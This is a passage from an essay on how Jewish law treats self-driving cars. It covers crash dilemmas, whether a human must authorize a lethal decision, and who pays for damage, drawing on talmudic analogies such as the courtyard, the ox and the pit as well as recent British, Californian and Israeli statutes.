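| Five people ahead, one on the sidewalk, occupants safe | Stay on course | No clear answer | May turn toward the one |
| One occupant, five people ahead, a cliff beside the road | Stay on the road | Stay on the road, if numbers do not matter | May protect the owner |
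| Five occupants, a truck ahead, one pedestrian beside the road | Stay on course | Protect the occupants, but never kill intentionally | May turn toward the pedestrian |

Bleich's view would help Nevins most in the truck case. If programming the car counts as rescue rather than killing, the car could protect its occupants without breaking Nevins's ban on intentional killing. Anyone who accepts Reiss's objection still faces the conflict between protecting the occupants and keeping the ban.

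A footnote in Bleich's article raises a different problem for giving occupants priority. The Hazon Ish held that Akiva let the traveler drink because the traveler owned the water. A third party with water would have to divide it between two thirsty people. A manufacturer deciding whom to protect looks more like that third party than like the traveler. Abraham answers that the programmer works for the driver and builds what the driver wants. That answer suits a private car better than a robotaxi, whose passenger neither owns the car nor chooses its software.

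### Must a human authorize the death?

Nevins's second ruling seems to bar cars from making such decisions. He writes that only humans have the right and responsibility to make life-and-death decisions, and that they must "authorize lethal actions, whether in transportation, medicine or in warfare". But in his discussion of cars, he says people should be consulted in any life-or-death situation unless the delay would itself endanger life.

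The exception applies to nearly all collisions, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 44 feet every second and a remote supervisor would hardly have time to understand the picture on the screen. The duty to consult matters more when events unfold slowly. For example, if people on foot were blocking a car's escape from an approaching wildfire, there might be a minute to ask someone whether the car should push through.

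In a sudden crash, the only human decision is the one made in advance. Nevins's discussion of weapons suggests that an advance decision is not enough. He distinguishes systems that need a person's approval for each use of force from those that a person can interrupt and those that inform people only afterward. If humans only set the goals and review the results, he calls the system "fully autonomous". By that standard, when a car follows a rule about whom to hit, no human has authorized the particular death.

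But Nevins also proposes such a rule for cars, which would be pointless if every death needed separate approval. He probably accepts decisions made in advance when there is no time to ask. A car also differs from a weapon because its purpose is to carry people, and a death is a failure of that purpose. Still, a rule should count as authorization only if identifiable people have considered the choice and approved the outcome. Abraham distinguishes a specific instruction for a dilemma from general driving software that happens to produce a result. If a car's response emerged from its general training and nobody had examined that response, it would be hard to say that anyone had authorized it.

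Nevins's requirement that a human being make the life-and-death decision and answer for it is in tension with the argument that excuses programmers. Bleich and Sprung's group defend programming as a general effort at rescue rather than a decision to kill anyone. The more deliberately a company approves hitting one person to save five, the better it meets Nevins's requirement, but the more it resembles the driver whom Bleich forbids to swerve.

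Nevins has since used looser language. On his website, he says that a human "must remain responsible", which a person could do without approving each action. In a lecture reported by The JC (formerly the Jewish Chronicle), he said that whenever a life is at stake "a human needs to be in the mix". He gave the example of a drone sent to attack a troop carrier that then moves into a town full of children. He also wanted safeguards to stop a driverless car from speeding just because most drivers around it do.

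His reason was that humans feel responsible for their errors and that others can hold them responsible. If the company records who approved a rule written in advance, others can hold those people responsible for it. But the people who approved it are less likely to feel responsible, because they may never learn whom the car killed.

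## Who is responsible for the harm a self-driving car does

If a human has to remain responsible for a self-driving car, somebody has to pay when it damages another person's property. Nevins considers who that should be through two areas of halakha. The law of agency covers acts one person does for another, and the law of damages covers harm that people or their property cause.

### The car as a courtyard

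Jewish law generally treats an agent's act as the act of the principal, the person who gave the task. The Talmud derives this from the Passover lamb, which Exodus tells the whole community to slaughter although only one person does it. But there is no agency for a transgression. If A tells B to fetch an ox from C's barn and B steals it, B is responsible for the theft. He can't use A's orders as a defense, because God's command outranks them, though A still shares the moral blame.

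In tractate Bava Metzia 10b, two Babylonian sages limit this rule. A courtyard can acquire ownerless property for its owner when the property lands there, and the sages discuss what happens when the property belongs to somebody else. Ravina held that an agent takes the blame only if the law he broke also binds him. A courtyard has no duties, so its owner, as the principal, is liable. Rav Sama held that an agent takes the blame only if he could have refused, and a courtyard cannot refuse what people put in it.

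Nevins thinks a self-driving car is in the same position, since it has no legal duties and cannot decline an order that falls within its design. He writes that it would be absurd to punish a courtyard for "stealing" a goat or to whip a car for "murdering" a pedestrian. In his view, a person remains liable. He kept this view after chatbots became common. In *Thinking about AI*, a column for the New Jersey Jewish News, he acknowledged that newer systems draw their own conclusions from data, but he still called AI "a tool, not a person".

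Ravina's reason suits cars better than Rav Sama's. A self-driving car selects its own route and speed, and engineers could program it to refuse an unsafe trip. Someone might therefore argue that it has a kind of choice, but it would be much harder to argue that the Torah commands it to do anything.

The courtyard example shows that the car cannot be held responsible, but it does not show that the passenger is. In the talmudic examples, the principal ordered the theft or gained the goods, while a passenger who asks for a ride to the office has ordered nothing illegal. Nevins also cites a closer precedent from an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus. An owner whose sheep graze in another person's field is exempt if he had handed them to a competent adult, but liable if he had handed them to a child, because he left them without a capable guard. Liability for a car would then depend on who should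 have been guarding it.

### Passenger, owner or manufacturer

Nevins lists the designer, the manufacturer, the seller and the user as candidates, and thinks liability belongs to "the person most responsible for this specific action", but he says little about who that is. In his view, a manufacturer must build a reliable product, and a user must maintain it and follow the directions. Beyond that, he writes that there must "surely" be some doctrine of joint or several liability to divide the damage among the people involved. He doesn't propose shares, define "reliable", or discuss a manufacturer that changes a car's software after selling it.

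In February 2019, while the responsum was still a draft, Nevins worked through the problem in a sermon, *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?* He used a case from the Talmud about a chicken that hops around with a string caught on its foot and breaks things. The rabbis asked who owned the chicken, who owned the string, and whose fault it was that the bird got tangled.

Nevins compared this with a self-driving car that fails to yield and hits another car. The passenger, dealer, manufacturer and programmer may all have contributed, and having so many contributors might exempt them all. He questioned whether a programmer could be liable when an algorithm fails in one of millions of cars, months or years later. "I don't know the answer yet," he said. He suggested that the person closest to the action should be at least partly responsible, and could then sue whoever had created a defective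 system.

Nevins could have drawn more from the talmudic passage he appended to the sermon. The owner of the string was negligent if he left it lying about, but not if he had put it away safely, because the accident was then beyond his control. Someone who ties an ownerless string to the bird is also liable, as if he had dug a pit that people and animals then kick from place to place. A manufacturer that releases poorly tested software is negligent in the same way as the owner who left his string lying about, even if the software doesn't cause an accident until much later.

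In *Autonomous Car*, Rabbi Michael Abraham also compares the car to a moving pit, and adds that the pit is covered, since the car has mechanisms to prevent accidents. He would treat it like a car with a regular driver. If the victim could have protected himself, he bears the loss; otherwise, the person responsible for the car is liable.

The Mishnah also contains a precedent for the joint liability that Nevins wanted. In the first chapter of Bava Kamma, translated in Sefaria's *Seder Nezikin*, a person who helped cause part of the damage must pay as if he had caused all of it. The same chapter bases liability for oxen, pits and fires on a duty to guard them. For a robotaxi, that duty suggests that the company is liable, because it owns the car, maintains it and controls its software, while the passenger only chooses a destination. Nevins does not distinguish robotaxis from private cars, for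 which liability is harder to assign because the buyer maintains the brakes and the manufacturer maintains the software.

### The case for exempting the passenger

Rabbi Yosef Sprung, who with his colleagues defended programming cars to save more people, also wrote an article on damages with Rabbi Yisrael Meir Malka. They argue that passengers should not pay for accidents they could not have anticipated. The article, which Nevins summarizes at length, appeared in 2018 in volume 38 of Tehumin, an Israeli journal of halakha and society.

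The Hazon Ish had earlier ruled that people are liable for what a car or a motorized plow does once they have set it going, even if they take their hands off the controls. Sprung and Malka reply that a self-driving car is different because it acts independently, in ways its user could not have foreseen.

They support this with a distinction from Ramban (Nahmanides), a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi. A man who plows with an animal on the Sabbath is fully liable for the forbidden work, but a man who loads a walking donkey is not. Ramban explained that the plow animal wears a yoke and is like a tool in a craftsman's hand, while the donkey walks of its own accord, even if it pays some attention to its driver. A self-driving car stops, turns and reroutes by itself, so it resembles the donkey.

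The comparison to a donkey removes less liability than it seems to, because the donkey's owner must still guard it. Yeshiva.co's *Wrong Way Collision*, a rabbinical ruling on an ordinary crash, treats a human driver as someone who does damage with his own body and must pay even for an accident. The milder rules for animals apply when the animal moves of its own will. A self-driving car's passenger may therefore be free of the strictest rule, and its owner may be liable under a milder one. The donkey also fits the argument from the courtyard, since an animal can move independently without legal duties.

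Sprung and Malka draw another argument from the talmudic law of murder. If A ties B up in the path of a stream and releases the water, A has killed him as if he had shot an arrow, but if A causes a flood that might later overtake B, the water is a "second force" and A is not guilty of murder. They argue that a self-driving car's crash on the way to the office is also caused by a second force. Similarly, a person who lights a normally safe fire in his yard is not fully liable if an unusually strong wind carries it next door.

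The two rabbis also rely on the idea of permitted harm. When two people running in a park collide, both had a right to run and both knew the risk, so neither pays unless he was reckless. Sprung and Malka expect that as self-driving cars become common, people will accept them on the same terms. But the runners endanger each other equally, while a car endangers a pedestrian much more than the pedestrian endangers its passenger.

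Sprung and Malka's last argument concerns indirect damage. The Talmud exempts people from paying for one kind, grama, and makes them pay for another, garmei. Rabbis disagree about how to tell the two apart, but for negligence to count as garmei, the damage must generally be direct, immediate and certain. A crash is not a direct, immediate or certain result of ordering a ride. Nevins does classify a spoken request to a machine on the Sabbath as garmei, because the machine acts at once. This doesn't contradict Sprung and Malka, because the immediate result of ordering a ride is the ride, not a crash.

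Sefaria's teaching sheet *AI and Halachah* quotes the rule in the Shulchan Aruch that someone who causes damage indirectly is exempt from payment in human courts but still liable before Heaven.

These arguments make a good case for a passenger who had no reason to expect trouble, while they protect a company with a large fleet much less. An injury crash is as unexpected for one passenger as the freak wind. But Waymo's reported rate works out to about 180 injury crashes so far, whoever was at fault, and the company can confidently expect more.

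### Lichtenstein's warning

Nevins calls the article's treatment of damages "excellent" and disputes none of its steps, but he objects that the project is too narrow. Sprung and Malka do not ask whether a machine's decision is an extension of its owner's, or whether the distinction between harmless and dangerous animals applies to machines. They also do not discuss how Jewish principles should shape the car's programming. He worries more that people could send machines to do things and then plead indirect causation to avoid paying for damage and meeting other obligations.

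Nevins takes this worry from Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein (1933–2015), an Orthodox authority who lectured near the end of his life on Ramban's treatise about indirect damage. Lichtenstein imagined a brilliant thief who plans a robbery using tools that break in only indirectly, so that he never becomes liable. Some rabbis had already eased the Sabbath laws by citing the delay between an action and its result, and the independence of advanced systems. Lichtenstein asked whether the same reasoning would excuse damage. He noted that the two areas might differ, since Sabbath law concerns the action and the law of damages concerns the result, but he expected the problem to recur elsewhere. He wanted the leading authorities to enact a remedy.

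Nevins concludes that rabbis should perhaps be lenient about ritual, which is between people and God, and stricter about actions that can harm others. In support, he cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in "The Imperative of Responsibility" that earlier ethics dealt with the nearby effects of human action. Because technology has extended those effects to future generations and the earth itself, Jonas thought that responsibility had to extend to them too. His argument, which was mainly about the environment, gives companies a reason to look further ahead, but it doesn't help a court decide how to divide the cost of repairs.

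Unlike a passenger, Lichtenstein's thief intends the harm. By asking for a remedy, Lichtenstein also implied that existing law would often let the defendant go. His warning is therefore a reason to change the rules that Sprung and Malka describe, but it does not show that the two misread them.

Nevins proposes no such change, and none of his final rulings determines who must pay. His first question, about liability for what machines do, could include a wrecked car, but he answers it only for the Sabbath.

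### $10,000 of damage

Suppose a privately owned self-driving car does $10,000 of damage to a car parked on a public street. If the law treats it like an ox, the amount its owner owes depends on its record. An ox that has not gored before is "innocent", and its owner pays half, or $5,000. After it has gored three times, and its owner has received a warning each time, it is "forewarned", and he pays the full $10,000. The half payment can come only from the value of the ox, so if the self-driving car is worth $3,000 after the crash, the victim can collect no more than $3,000 of the $5,000.

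Nevins returned to the two kinds of ox in the lecture that The JC reported. He suggested that the law might distinguish a machine that its user could reasonably expect to work safely from one that had caused problems before. It's not obvious whether a car's record should include crashes by other cars. Oxen act independently, but thousands of cars run the same software, so similar crashes by three different cars might be enough to forewarn the owners of all of them.

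Whoever owes the $5,000 could also avoid paying it by admitting to the offense, because Jewish law treats the half-payment for an innocent ox as a fine. All Daf's *Half-Damage Is a Fine* explains why two talmudic sages disagreed about this payment. Rav Pappa thought that animals tend to do damage unless someone guards them, so the owner owes everything and the Torah lets him off half. Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, thought that they do not, so the owner owes nothing for the damage itself and the half is a fine to encourage him to guard his animal. The law follows Rav Huna. According to My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 64*, a person who admits to an offense that carries a fine does not have to pay it, even if witnesses come forward later.

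Nevins infers in a footnote that an owner who reports a crash to the authorities might owe nothing. The inference is shaky, because the Talmudic rule concerns an admission in court, and a report to the police may not count. The fine would be hard to collect anyway. Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 15b* explains that only judges with the ancient form of ordination could impose fines, so the courts of Babylonia did not collect them, though they could excommunicate an owner until he removed the danger. On that model, the owner of a faulty car might not have to pay the fine but would have to stop using the car.

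A more basic problem with the half payment is that the second chapter of Mishnah Bava Kamma, which Nevins cites, doesn't support it. He reaches the half payment through the categories of "tooth and hoof", which cover the damage animals do by eating and walking around. An animal counts as forewarned for these acts from the start, so its owner pays in full. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 1*, an owner whose ox treads on a pot pays the full price. He pays half if the ox was kicking, if its feet sent pebbles flying, or if a piece of the broken pot then broke another one.

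Liability also depends on where the damage happens. Owners pay for tooth and hoof damage on the victim's property but not in a public place, as Rabbi Tarfon points out in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 5*. The owner of an innocent ox that gores in public still pays half the damages. So if a self-driving car's ordinary driving counts as "hoof", the owner of a car that does $10,000 of damage owes the full amount if it crashes into a private garden and nothing if the same crash happens in the street.

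| Rule | Payment for $10,000 of damage |
|---|---|
| Innocent ox | $5,000 from the owner, up to the value of the car |
| Innocent ox, if the owner admits the damage first | Nothing |
| Forewarned ox | $10,000 from the owner |
| Tooth and hoof, on a public street | Nothing |
| Tooth and hoof, on the victim's property | $10,000 from the owner |
| Sprung and Malka, for an accident the passenger could not have anticipated | Nothing from the passenger |

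Half payment for a crash in the street therefore fits only if the car's behavior was abnormal, like goring or kicking. The rule for flying pebbles doesn't justify half payment there, because the owner is also exempt for damage they cause in public. On private property he owes half the damage from pebbles as compensation, and Sefaria's *Ketubot 41b* shows that he must pay it even if he admits the damage. The exemption for admitting damage applies only to the innocent ox, but Nevins's footnote attaches it to a discussion of tooth and hoof.

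### Who pays the speeding ticket?

In the lecture, Nevins imagined the police stopping a driverless car for speeding along with the traffic while its user is asleep in the back seat, and asked, "who pays the ticket?" He said the user has "a pretty good defence", since he can tell the police to go after the engineers. Nevins also asked what would happen if the speeding car had an accident. In the 2019 sermon, he had leaned toward holding the person closest to the action responsible first. The sleeping user is the closest person, but it is hard to blame him for the speed.

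Legislators have begun to hold companies responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, makes the company behind an authorized self-driving system responsible for how the car drives. It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offenses while the system is in control. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, much as Nevins proposed in his sermon. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. In Israel, the Knesset's *Law Amending the Traffic Ordinance (No. 130)* (2022) counts the holder of a self-driving car's operating permit as its owner. Halakha often accepts civil law in matters of money, under the talmudic principle that "the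 law of the kingdom is law", so a rabbinical court could take such rules into account when deciding who should pay.
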